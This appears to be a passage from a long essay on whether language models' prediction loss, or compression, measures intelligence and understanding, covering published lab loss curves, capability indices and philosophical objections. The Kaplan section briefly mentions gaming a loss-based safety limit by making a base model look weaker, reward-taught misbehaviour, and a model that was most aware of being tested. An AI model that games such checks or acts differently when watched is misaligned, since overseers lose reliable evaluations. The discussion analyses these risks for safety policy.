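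Test contamination could also distort the comparison. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with 200 tokens each would make up about one part in 75 million of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, so memorizing the answers would raise a model's score while hardly changing its loss on new text. If only some developers' models were contaminated, those models would lie above the line, so the tight fit suggests that uneven contamination was not a big factor. But contamination that grows with model size wouldn't disturb the line, because bigger models can store more of their training text and would therefore both memorize more of the answers and compress better.

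### OpenAI's loss curve

For years the leading labs kept their models' loss secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published a series of loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI's many techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from a simpler process: training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. Pachocki considers progress in training better compressors key to understanding AI's advances.

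GPT-3.5 had a prediction loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are for base models, before any post-training, on a fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. OpenAI gives them as log-perplexity, in natural-log units, so dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a similar surge of advances in pretraining itself could come as soon as 2027.

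These differences look small. A model with a loss of 0.99 typically assigns the correct token a probability of 37% (the geometric mean), and one with a loss of 0.76 assigns it 47%.

The loss has also begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published points. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November, so at the recent pace OpenAI would take two or three months to reach 0.70.

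Pachocki wants developers to use the measure for safety. Labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. One advantage of loss is that it can keep falling after models answer every question on a benchmark. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

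Knowing the next model's loss in advance isn't the same as knowing what the model will be able to do, so it is doubtful how much warning the loss gives. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale. Researchers matched abilities to losses after seeing both. The entry for losses from 0.70 to 0.68 is a forecast, but "further transformative capabilities" is too vague to be proved wrong.

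Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose a model compresses a file of 1,000 tokens to 1,000 bits, a loss of 1 bit per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 longer tokens, the loss rises to 1.11 bits per token, although the compressed file is no larger. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the blog reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the chart understates the improvement between those two models. Measuring loss in bits per byte would avoid the problem.

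The blog also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. The blog's author doubts that this explains the curve. Using a lab's own code may also create a subtler problem. If AI models wrote part of the code, newer models may predict it more easily because they trained on similar output.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

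Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most relevant point here is that base-model loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The table gives some of the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures come from a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

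| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Epoch estimates that the best models improve by 16.6 points a year, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI used that method to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the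 more capable o3.

Yet across the ten Claude models for which 机器之心 gives both figures, including three unreleased ones, the correlation between loss and score is −0.98, stronger than in Huang's study. It is strong because the 2026 models are far ahead of the older ones on both measures, so it is of little use for predicting which of two models with similar losses will score higher. Three of the ten have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 10 points. An unreleased Claude model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238) but also a lower score (175.8).

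The losses in the table also can't be compared between labs, because a loss has meaning only for a particular text and a particular way of dividing it into tokens. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale. If OpenAI's scale were the same, Claude 1 would be a far better predictor than anything OpenAI has built since. Setting one limit for all labs would therefore require a common test.

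Kaplan's second drawback is that a limit on loss is easy to game. The limit would forbid a loss below some value, so a developer would benefit from making its base model look like a worse predictor than it is. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add another training objective, or let the test text differ in format from the training text. None of these changes would necessarily make the model less capable after reinforcement learning. The developer would lose almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. By contrast, a model that does badly on a capability index is normally a worse product. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but can be arbitrarily capable.

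The remaining drawback is mainly about safety. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push labs towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. His preliminary evidence comes from automated audits of four Claude models from the same generation. Those with stronger base models misbehaved less, but the strongest was also the most aware of being tested. He would still track loss as an early warning, alongside measures of finished models.

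### Progress at a fixed perplexity

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 raises the question of how much progress leaves no trace in the loss at all. Ivanov estimated this in November 2026 for open-weight reasoning models, whose base models anyone can download and test. He used 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. He measured every base model's loss on text that appeared after the models' training data ended, corrected for the tokenizer, and fitted

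capability index = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain for models with equal loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds elsewhere, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

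The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and the estimate hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text, on code or on a mixture of other material. This partly answers another of Ord's objections, that OpenAI's use of code makes recent models look better than they are because developers now train them on more code.

Nineteen models is still a small sample. The release date is also a proxy for anything that improved over time, including post-training and changes to the pretraining data that raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on Ivanov's test text. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, especially under a cap, when labs would put all their effort into whatever the cap didn't cover.

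OpenAI's history suggests that the share isn't constant, and that a given drop in loss doesn't bring a fixed gain in ability, even within one company. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in the period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. In 2026 the loss fell several times faster than before, but according to 机器之心's report on METR's analysis, the capability index didn't speed up as much.

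### What an average hides

One reason is that a rare skill, such as predicting the culprit's name in the detective novel, barely changes the average loss. A skill that saves 10 bits once in a million tokens lowers the loss by only 0.00001 bits per token. The labs published their losses to three decimal places, and a change of one in the last place is about 0.0014 bits. A model could gain more than a hundred such skills before the published loss changed by that much.

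A large fall in loss could come from many new skills. The loss fell by 0.21 bits per token between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is as much as 20,000 skills would save if each saved about 0.00001 bits per token. But a model could save the same amount by predicting the layout and naming conventions of OpenAI's code slightly better in every line. The total doesn't show how much of the saving came from each.

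An average over different kinds of text has a similar problem, since a gain on one kind can cancel a loss on another. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the Paloma benchmark so that researchers needn't assume a result on one kind of text extends to the rest. It measures how well models fit each of 546 domains of English and code, from individual Reddit forums to particular programming languages.

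Loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, so a model with lower loss can do worse at a task. Suppose two models have to copy a string of 1,000 tokens, always choosing the most probable token. The first gives every correct token a probability of 90%, so it copies the string perfectly. The second gives 999 of the correct tokens a probability of 99.9% but the other only 0.1%, and it gets that token wrong. The first model's loss is 0.152 bits per token, and the second's is 0.011 bits, less than a tenth as much.

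*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that such cases are unavoidable for a broad class of transformers. If such a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but still makes a mistake. Changing one token in a long enough input barely alters the model's output, so the model confidently makes the same predictions as before. One wrong token adds little to the compressed length of a long string, even though it can ruin a proof or a program.

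### Networks that predict equally well

Even the lowest possible loss doesn't determine what a network can do, as Hong Liu, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained networks to fill in missing tokens, a task similar to next-token prediction. They used simplified artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew, so they could tell when a network had reached the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. Then they tested how well the networks did after further training on other tasks.

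The researchers found that training for longer, using a bigger network and changing the training algorithm each improved the results on those tasks, with the loss still at its minimum. Since all the networks predicted equally well, the differences must lie in how they arrived at their predictions. A network that works like a lookup table can predict as well as one that has learned the grammar, but its internal representations are less useful for other tasks.

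Flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did correlate with better results. Hong Liu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the randomness in ordinary training, which uses a small batch of examples at a time, tends to lead a network towards flatter solutions. This explains why training can keep improving a network after its loss has stopped falling.

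Flatness can be interpreted in terms of description length. If small changes to the weights don't increase the loss, a sender can round the weights coarsely and state them in fewer bits. Two networks with the same loss then have two-part codes of different lengths, and the one with the shorter code did better on new tasks. The result therefore counts against prediction loss as a measure of ability, but it fits well with compression as a measure, provided that the compressed size includes the model. However, the artificial languages are very simple, and no large language model has reached the minimum possible loss on real text.

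### Whether post-training only draws out what is there

Defenders of the compression argument can respond to cases like o3 by saying that pretraining put the ability into the model and post-training merely made it usable. Pachocki's remark about harnessing suggests this view, and Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining equips a model with knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

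A model's factual knowledge surely can't come mainly from a reward that records only whether an answer was correct. Such a reward carries at most one bit per attempt, so ten million attempts would supply at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. That is far too little to teach a model chemistry, history and a dozen programming languages.

The reply is also plausible for some kinds of reasoning. If a problem takes 20 steps and the base model chooses the right step half the time, it will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance of a correct step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. The base model was already likely to choose each correct step, and training raised the log probability of each by less than one bit. If the base model had given each correct step a probability of only 1%, it would succeed once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, and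 training would have no successes to reward. On this view, a lower loss makes more problems learnable, though developers can partly overcome the limit by starting with easier problems.

A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts can't solve it in any practical sense, so for users, the ability comes from the training that makes the model succeed often enough to be useful. Reinforcement learning can also produce ability without a corpus. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. Its training used little outside information but an enormous amount of computing, and it produced an ability the network didn't have before.

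If defenders credit compression with every skill a model shows after post-training, no result could count against their claim. A testable version is that among base models given the same post-training, those with lower loss end up more capable. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through post-training at the same time, and Fable, which has the lower loss, scores two points higher. This fits the claim, but it is only one pair. Giving GPT-4.5's base model the training that produced o3 would be a more informative test.

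### Scoring the whole system as a compressor

Another response is to widen the measure to cover reasoning, tools and search. Pachocki notes that letting a model reason step by step doesn't lower its perplexity. *Agentic System as Compressor* proposes measuring a complete agent instead, meaning a model with its tools and the program that runs them. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both know the task, and the receiver has the agent. The agent's score is the number of extra bits the sender must send for the receiver to produce an acceptable result.

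Which answers are acceptable depends on the task. In one task, the agent must design a protein that passes certain checks, and any sequence that passes is acceptable. The sender runs the agent with N different random seeds, which fix its otherwise random choices, and looks for a seed that produces a passing sequence. It then sends that seed's number, which takes log₂ N bits, rounded up, or 10 bits for 1,024 seeds. If every seed fails, the sender instead uses arithmetic coding to encode a reference answer with the model's probabilities. The sender also includes one bit to indicate which method the receiver should use.

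Comparing the average code length with and without a tool shows what the tool contributes. If a chess model puts 20% of its probability on illegal moves, a program that rules those moves out and scales up the rest saves log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, per move. The added components shortened the code in all five small settings tested, which included chess, protein design and answering questions with retrieved documents. Code length can also show progress that a success rate misses, because two agents may both fail every time while one gives the reference answer a much higher probability.

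However, the code length doesn't include the agent itself, so a tool that contained the answers would shorten the code to almost nothing, as in the Wikipedia trick. The number of bits also depends on how many seeds the sender may try, so allowing many tries can make a poor agent look good. When many answers are acceptable, the score is largely a success rate expressed in bits. An agent that always succeeds within 1,024 seeds needs 11 bits per task, and one that never does needs the full length of the reference answer plus one bit.

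This kind of compression tracks ability more closely than base-model loss does because it reflects what the finished system can produce. For the same reason, it gives less support to the original argument, which was about what a model must learn in order to predict the next token.

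## Whether compressing well is enough for understanding

Premise 5 holds that capturing the regularities in a text is understanding, or a large part of it. But a model might do well on every test without understanding anything. Philosophers have long debated similar claims about people and scientific theories, and most of their objections also apply to language models.

### Explaining more with less

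Chaitin's dictum that comprehension is compression resembles an earlier idea in the philosophy of science. In 1974 Michael Friedman argued that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Physicists once had to accept as separate facts that squeezing a gas raises its pressure and that light gases leak through small holes faster than heavy ones. With the kinetic theory, they could derive both from the motion of molecules.

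Counting facts is hard because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman added a technical condition to prevent this. Philip Kitcher criticized the condition and counted patterns of argument instead. On his account, a theory unifies its subject if a few patterns yield many conclusions. Description length avoids the problem more simply, since two joined laws take as many bits to state as two separate ones.

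Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), turned this idea into a claim of identity. His definition compares two people, and says that one understands an object better than the other, in a given context, to the extent that she has a representation and a process for unpacking it such that

- together they can generate more information about the object, of a kind that is useful in that context,
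- this includes at least some information about what is relevant there, and
- the representation is accurate and has a shorter description.

Generating more about an object from the same description, or the same from a shorter one, counts as understanding it better. The object can be anything, including a person, a painting, a war or a proof.

One of his examples is a fellow graduate student who memorized a long proof word for word for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers only the general strategy and the rules of the system, and can use them to rebuild this proof and many others.

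Some ways of shortening a proof don't help anyone understand it. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, for example, someone could remember a rule for the run and memorize the rest. Wilkenfeld replies that his definition is about people, who would rarely remember a proof that way, and that the shortcuts people do find useful generally help them understand. This reply doesn't apply to language models, because a network with billions of weights can save bits with patterns that no person would use. One could therefore accept his account of people and still reject premise 5.

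Wilkenfeld also accepts an awkward consequence of his view. Suppose 22 noisy measurements lie around a quadratic curve. Recording them exactly takes the curve's three coefficients and 22 corrections. If a tenth-degree curve follows the noise closely enough to need no corrections, its 11 coefficients are a shorter record. Wilkenfeld grants that the more complicated curve gives more understanding of those measurements alone. The quadratic is better for understanding their place in the wider world because it predicts new measurements more accurately, so which description is better depends on data that nobody has collected yet.

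### Adding compression to the Turing test

In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997) proposed requiring a machine to have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain" as well as pass the Turing test (as quoted in Sanghi and Dowe, 2003, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*). According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, one purpose of the requirement was to dismiss the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument.

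Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce sensible answers without understanding a word. Bishop's *Dancing with Pixies* sets out the argument as Searle stated it in 1994. Searle uses the room to support the premise that syntax (rules about the forms of symbols) is not sufficient for semantics (what they mean). He adds that programs are purely formal and that minds have content, and concludes that programs are not minds.

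A compression requirement rules out a rulebook that lists a reply to every possible remark, like Block's lookup table. But Searle's argument doesn't depend on the length of the rulebook, because even a short one contains only rules about symbols, and the man who follows it still doesn't know what they mean. Someone who thinks the whole room understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't, has already rejected the argument and may take a compact rulebook as evidence of understanding.

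A system that isn't a lookup table may still lack intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that there may be physically possible ways to simulate intelligence without having it. For instance, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small program, about 960 lines long, that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, where the human average is about 100. It identified the type of question from keywords and applied simple rules, such as checking whether a series of numbers rose by equal steps. Most questions needed some reformatting by hand, and the program did badly on tests of language and general knowledge.

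This result caused trouble for a test based directly on compression. In the late 1990s Hernández-Orallo had helped develop the C-test, which asks for the next letter in a series. An easy series is "a, d, g, j", which continues with m. A harder one is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", where two series alternate and the answer is g. The difficulty of a series x is

Kt(x) = min (length of p + log of p's running time), over all programs p that output x

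People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their IQ test scores. But a simple program did well on IQ tests, which showed that a specialized program could also do well on the C-test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe treat the ability to find patterns as necessary but possibly not sufficient for intelligence.

### A zip program

The simplest counterexample is a program that makes zip files, which compresses text without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann agree that the program lacks understanding, but reply that its compression still depends on structure in the text. It finds repeated strings and common symbols, so it can crudely predict what comes next. That is why Delétang and colleagues could use gzip to generate data.

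Gzip has no understanding of the subject of the text it compresses. It uses the same methods on a physics textbook and a cookbook, and a better version that found longer repeats would be no closer to understanding physics. So someone who identifies compression with understanding can't just say that gzip has a little understanding and a language model has much more. If understanding comes in degrees, it must also depend on what the compressor's regularities are about.

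### Kepler and the stenographer

The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Kepler reduced the records to three laws. Queloz and Beckmann imagine an ingenious stenographer who rewrites the same records in shorthand. The shorthand also takes up much less room, but we learn nothing new about the planets from it.

The stenographer might even produce a smaller file than Kepler. Suppose Brahe wrote down a planet's position in degrees and minutes. There are 21,600 possible positions, so recording one takes 14.4 bits. If Kepler's laws narrow it down to about five, recording which one is right takes 2.3 bits, a saving of about 12 bits per entry. If each entry also has a few sentences about the weather and the instrument, good shorthand could easily save 200 bits.

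Queloz and Beckmann reply that Kepler found regularities in the motion of the planets, while the stenographer found them in the way Brahe described it. The stenographer's shorthand would work on other texts with the same vocabulary, but it can't predict where Venus will be next month. They call compression "promiscuous" because people can compress the same data by grasping very different structures.

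The best possible compressor would use both the laws and the shorthand, so a defender of the identity view could say that perfect compression requires Kepler's insight. But every real compressor is imperfect, and we can't tell from its score which regularities it has missed. A language model might make a saving like the stenographer's by getting better at predicting layout and stock phrases.

### One operator for all of logic

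Logicians usually have separate symbols for "and", "or", "not" and "if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single operator, the Sheffer stroke, can replace them all. A ↑ B means "not both A and B", so A ↑ A means "not A", and "A or B" becomes

(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

Four years later Jean Nicod used this operator to derive standard propositional logic from a single axiom. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 1993 that such systems are a problem for Friedman and Kitcher. A system with one operator and one axiom is more unified than the usual ones, yet it is much harder to understand or reason with.

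Queloz and Beckmann answer with the two-part code. Having fewer operators shortens the model, but it lengthens everything people write with them. "A if and only if B" takes three symbols in ordinary notation. The version that Queloz and Beckmann build from strokes takes 23, not counting brackets, and even a neater one takes 11:

((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)) ↑ (A ↑ B)

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a logician can define "or" and the other operators as abbreviations, once, in a few lines. After that, her formulas are as short as anyone else's. For a large body of reasoning, the total description length hardly depends on which operators she starts from. The disadvantage of the bare stroke system is that it is hard for people to use, which description length doesn't measure.

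Wilkenfeld has a more direct reply, since his definition requires a person to be able to unpack the representation. He says most people learn the stroke system by brute memorization, so for them it doesn't count as compression in his sense. This answers the objection by making understanding depend on who is reasoning.

As Queloz and Beckmann point out, Sheffer's discovery that one operator is enough does help someone who wants to understand logic itself. The same short description can therefore give insight into one subject while making it harder to think about another.

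### Wisdom without principles

The opposite objection is that some understanding involves no compression. Aristotle thought that people with practical wisdom judge particular cases well without applying explicit rules. A wise judge or a master craftsman may not be able to state any principle that covers what they know.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that a compressed representation needn't consist of statements. A chess grandmaster can see that a position is bad without being able to say why. A wise person can't have stored every detail of every past case, but she recognizes which features of a new case matter and what is likely to help. Queloz and Beckmann take her success with new cases as evidence that she has compressed her experience.

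The reply is plausible, but it makes the claim about compression hard to test. If any success with new cases counts as evidence of compression, we can't use practical wisdom to check whether understanding always involves compression. An independent test would have to estimate how much information the wise person stores, as researchers have done for networks.

### Understanding as a model of the subject

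Queloz and Beckmann begin their own account by asking why people have a concept of understanding at all. They answer that we need to know whom to trust and whom to learn from. We want people whose competence will hold up in unfamiliar situations, but we usually see only a little of their past performance, mostly in routine conditions.

Asking about understanding is a quick way to find out whether someone can handle unfamiliar problems. A new driver may know only that she should stop if the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid that circulates through the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can block its flow. If the mechanic can also explain what would happen if some other part failed, that suggests she could cope with faults she has never seen.

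So the concept works as a proxy for competence, but Queloz and Beckmann don't equate understanding with competence. Two students can both get a perfect score on an exam even if only one of them would cope with a different exam. On their definition, a system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps it predict and compress the domain's data. A mental model here is an internal representation that preserves the connections between things in the domain. Understanding is deeper when the model is more compact, predicts new data more accurately and covers a wider range of new data.

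Understanding allows compression because anything one can predict needn't be stored separately. Queloz and Beckmann therefore call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. They distinguish the mental model from the shorter description of the data that it makes possible, and both from any shortening of the model itself. On this view, Chaitin's dictum is right that understanding usually brings compression, but wrong to equate the two.

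This is still close to the identity view, since their definition requires anything that understands a domain to be able to compress its data. The difference is that compressing well is not enough for understanding the subject, because a short description may come from the structure of the notation, as the stenographer's does.

We therefore have to ask which structure a language model has captured. It might be a table of which words tend to follow which, English grammar, or the structure of what the text describes. Grammar is much deeper than the table, but it is still a fact about language. A single model can have all three, and we can't tell from its bits per byte how much each contributes. This account makes premise 5 more plausible, but only for subjects where premise 4 already holds.

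### Opaque understanding

Queloz and Beckmann think that people form mental models as if they were minimizing

L(future data given M) + λ L(M)

where M is the model and λ is the importance of keeping it simple. Nobody can measure the first term in advance, so people use past data in its place. With λ = 1, this gives the ordinary two-part code.

They see several reasons for people to prefer simple models. Memory is limited, and a model has to be easy enough to use in one's head. The other reasons are social. An expert who wants people to trust her has to show quickly that she understands, and a teacher has to fit what she knows into a few lessons. A few clear principles help with both. Combining simplicity with predictive power gives four forms of understanding.

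| | Predicts weakly | Predicts well |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | Schematic, as in much of history | Elegant, such as Newton's laws |
| Complex model | Nascent, such as Brahe's records | Opaque, such as large climate models and neural networks |

Opaque understanding allows good predictions but is too complicated to explain or pass on. Queloz and Beckmann expect it wherever a system is mainly under pressure to be accurate. Ordinary training is such a case because it ignores the length of the weights, which amounts to setting λ to zero. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 140 GB, while Kepler's laws fit on a postcard. On their account, such a system can still understand its subject, so a network's complexity doesn't prove that it lacks understanding.

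In people, a clear explanation is strong evidence of a good mental model, since it is hard to keep explaining a subject well without one. Language models can also write clear explanations, but these may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites research in which models sometimes had an internal representation of the correct answer before they wrote out the reasoning that was meant to lead to it.

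Other signs of understanding on Queloz and Beckmann's list may be more useful for judging models. One is the ability to say what would happen if conditions were different. Another is making mistakes that follow a pattern. Someone who understands a subject tends to go wrong where her assumptions fail, while someone who doesn't makes erratic errors.

### What words refer to

Some objections would remain even if a model compressed text as well as possible. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what the words mean, because the text doesn't include the things the words are about. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages two stranded people send each other. The octopus might imitate one of them convincingly in small talk. But if the other person described a new device made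 from coconuts and rope and asked for advice, the octopus would have no idea what the message was about, because it has never seen a coconut or a rope.

The octopus example combines two objections. The first is that the octopus might fail to give useful advice. This can be tested, because the failure would show up as a worse prediction. The second is that even perfect predictions wouldn't connect the octopus's words to coconuts. Compression rates can't test this, because the compressed size depends only on the text and the model. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid its people call "water" is a different substance. If the people there wrote the same books as we do, a model would compress both libraries equally well, even though "water" refers to a different substance in each.

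Millière and Buckner survey several replies from philosophers. One starts from Putnam and Saul Kripke's view that the same is true of people. Someone who knows almost nothing about the physicist Richard Feynman can still refer to him, because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to the people who first gave it to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer in the same way, if the model counts as part of the community of speakers.

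Kripke held that a speaker must also intend to use the name as others did, and it's unclear whether a language model has intentions. Some philosophers think that the model's design takes the place of an intention, or that borrowing a name doesn't require one. Jessica Pepp argues that even mechanical repetition can pass on reference. If she is right, reference doesn't depend on compression, since a program that copies stored sentences would refer as well as the best language model.

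Another reply is that the meaning of a word comes largely from its relations to other words. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither refers to a clear object in the world. This view suits the compression argument much better, because relations between concepts, such as Sutskever's example that red is closer to orange than to blue, are regularities that a model can learn from text.

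However, Block's version of this theory includes a concept's links to perception and action. A model that only reads and writes text has no such links in any straightforward sense, though one that also takes in images and controls a machine may have some. It is also disputed whether statistical relations between words amount to the logical relations the theory requires.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that post-training could help a model's internal states represent the world. On the theory they use, an internal state represents something in the world only if it has the function of carrying information about it. Next-token prediction doesn't seem to give a state that function, since it rewards only correct tokens, but they argue that training on people's preferences can. If they are right, two models with the same compression rate could differ in whether their internal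 states represent the world.

### Where a statement came from

Kelly raises a different objection, that training preserves the statistical patterns that recur in text but not the links between particular statements and their evidence. A medical paper might say that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cite the trial that found this. A model trained on many such papers learns what claims and citations look like and may produce a convincing example of each, even if no trial supports the claim. Kelly concludes that better prediction alone can't make a model's statements evidence-based.

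The model's weights alone don't preserve most citations, apart from famous references that appear often enough to be worth storing. The compression is still lossless, because anyone with both the model and the compressed file can restore every citation exactly.

The objection is also more about trust than understanding. Most people understand that the heart pumps blood even though they can't remember where they learned it. But a doctor can usually look up the evidence when challenged, and her colleagues can hold her responsible if she made a claim up. A model that searches for documents and cites them can partly restore this link to evidence, but it does so by consulting the evidence itself, and a reader still has to check that the document supports the claim.

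### Compressing the past and facing the future

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that compressing past data is different from handling novelty. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. He measures how far a task goes beyond training with a ratio that he calls generalization difficulty:

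K(S given T) / K(S)

Here S is a program that solves the new task, T is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and K is the length of the shortest description.

Suppose a robot practises in mazes where every correct turn is to the left. The rule "keep turning left" solves them all and takes perhaps 50 bits to state. If the correct turns in new mazes can go either way, the robot needs a search procedure of, say, 2,000 bits. Knowing the old rule saves almost none of those bits, so the ratio of the bits it still needs to the bits it would need without the old rule is close to 1. If the new mazes were like the original ones, the old rule would solve them with almost no additional bits, and the ratio would be close to 0.

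The shortest description of the practice mazes leaves out everything that would help in the new ones. A learner preparing for an uncertain future might do better to remember some details that haven't yet been useful. Wilkenfeld encountered the same problem with his 22 measurements, and it is why Queloz and Beckmann distinguish between describing past data and describing future data.

One reply is that a large enough corpus contains mazes of every kind, so narrow rules like "keep turning left" compress it badly. This helps to the extent that future data resemble some part of the corpus, and the generalization bounds for short descriptions cover only that case. In the orbit experiment, the network made near-perfect predictions without learning the law it needed for a new question.

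AI systems have proved theorems, which shows that they can cope with a good deal of novelty, but because these systems were post-trained, their proofs aren't a clean test of compression. Researchers can compare base models on tasks unlike anything in their training text to measure whether lower loss alone prepares a model for new situations.

### Robins and penguins

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models trade compression against meaning when they form concepts. Grouping things loses information. If a list can contain eight kinds of bird, writing "bird" in place of the exact kind saves 3 bits per entry, but the reader can no longer tell a robin from a penguin.

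Shani and colleagues took the human groupings from classic psychology experiments in which people sorted items into categories and rated how typical each one was. For the models, they grouped words by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent tokens. They scored each grouping on how much information it kept about the individual items and how much the items within a group differed.

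The models' categories broadly matched people's, so the models had learned that robins and penguins belong in the same category. But they captured finer distinctions poorly, such as people's judgement that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. By the study's measure, the models compressed their concepts more efficiently than people, who kept distinctions that made their concepts less compact.

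This counts against the idea that the most compressed concepts are the best understood. People may keep the extra detail because it helps them act. Someone who wants a bird that can fly away, for example, has to know more about penguins than that they are birds. That explanation would also fit Chollet's point about keeping information for later.

But the study measured lossy compression, and the argument from next-token prediction is about lossless compression. To predict text well, a model has to represent that robins fly and penguins don't, because this affects which words come next. Embeddings of single words also miss whatever the network later computes from the rest of a sentence. The finding therefore doesn't show that lowering a model's prediction loss removes such distinctions.

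### Disputes about evidence and disputes about words

Evidence could settle some disagreements about whether a model understands, even if the evidence is hard to get. If two researchers agreed on everything the model does and on how every part of its network works, they would know whether it used facts about the planets or only patterns in how people write about them. They would also know how far its abilities extended to new situations and whether it blurred distinctions that people make.

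They might still disagree about Searle's room. If one of them thinks that no formal program can have meaning, the details of the program won't change her mind. Those details also won't settle a disagreement about whether borrowed words really refer or whether only persons can understand. Millière and Buckner note that researchers often leave such assumptions unstated, even though they determine which evidence the researchers will accept.

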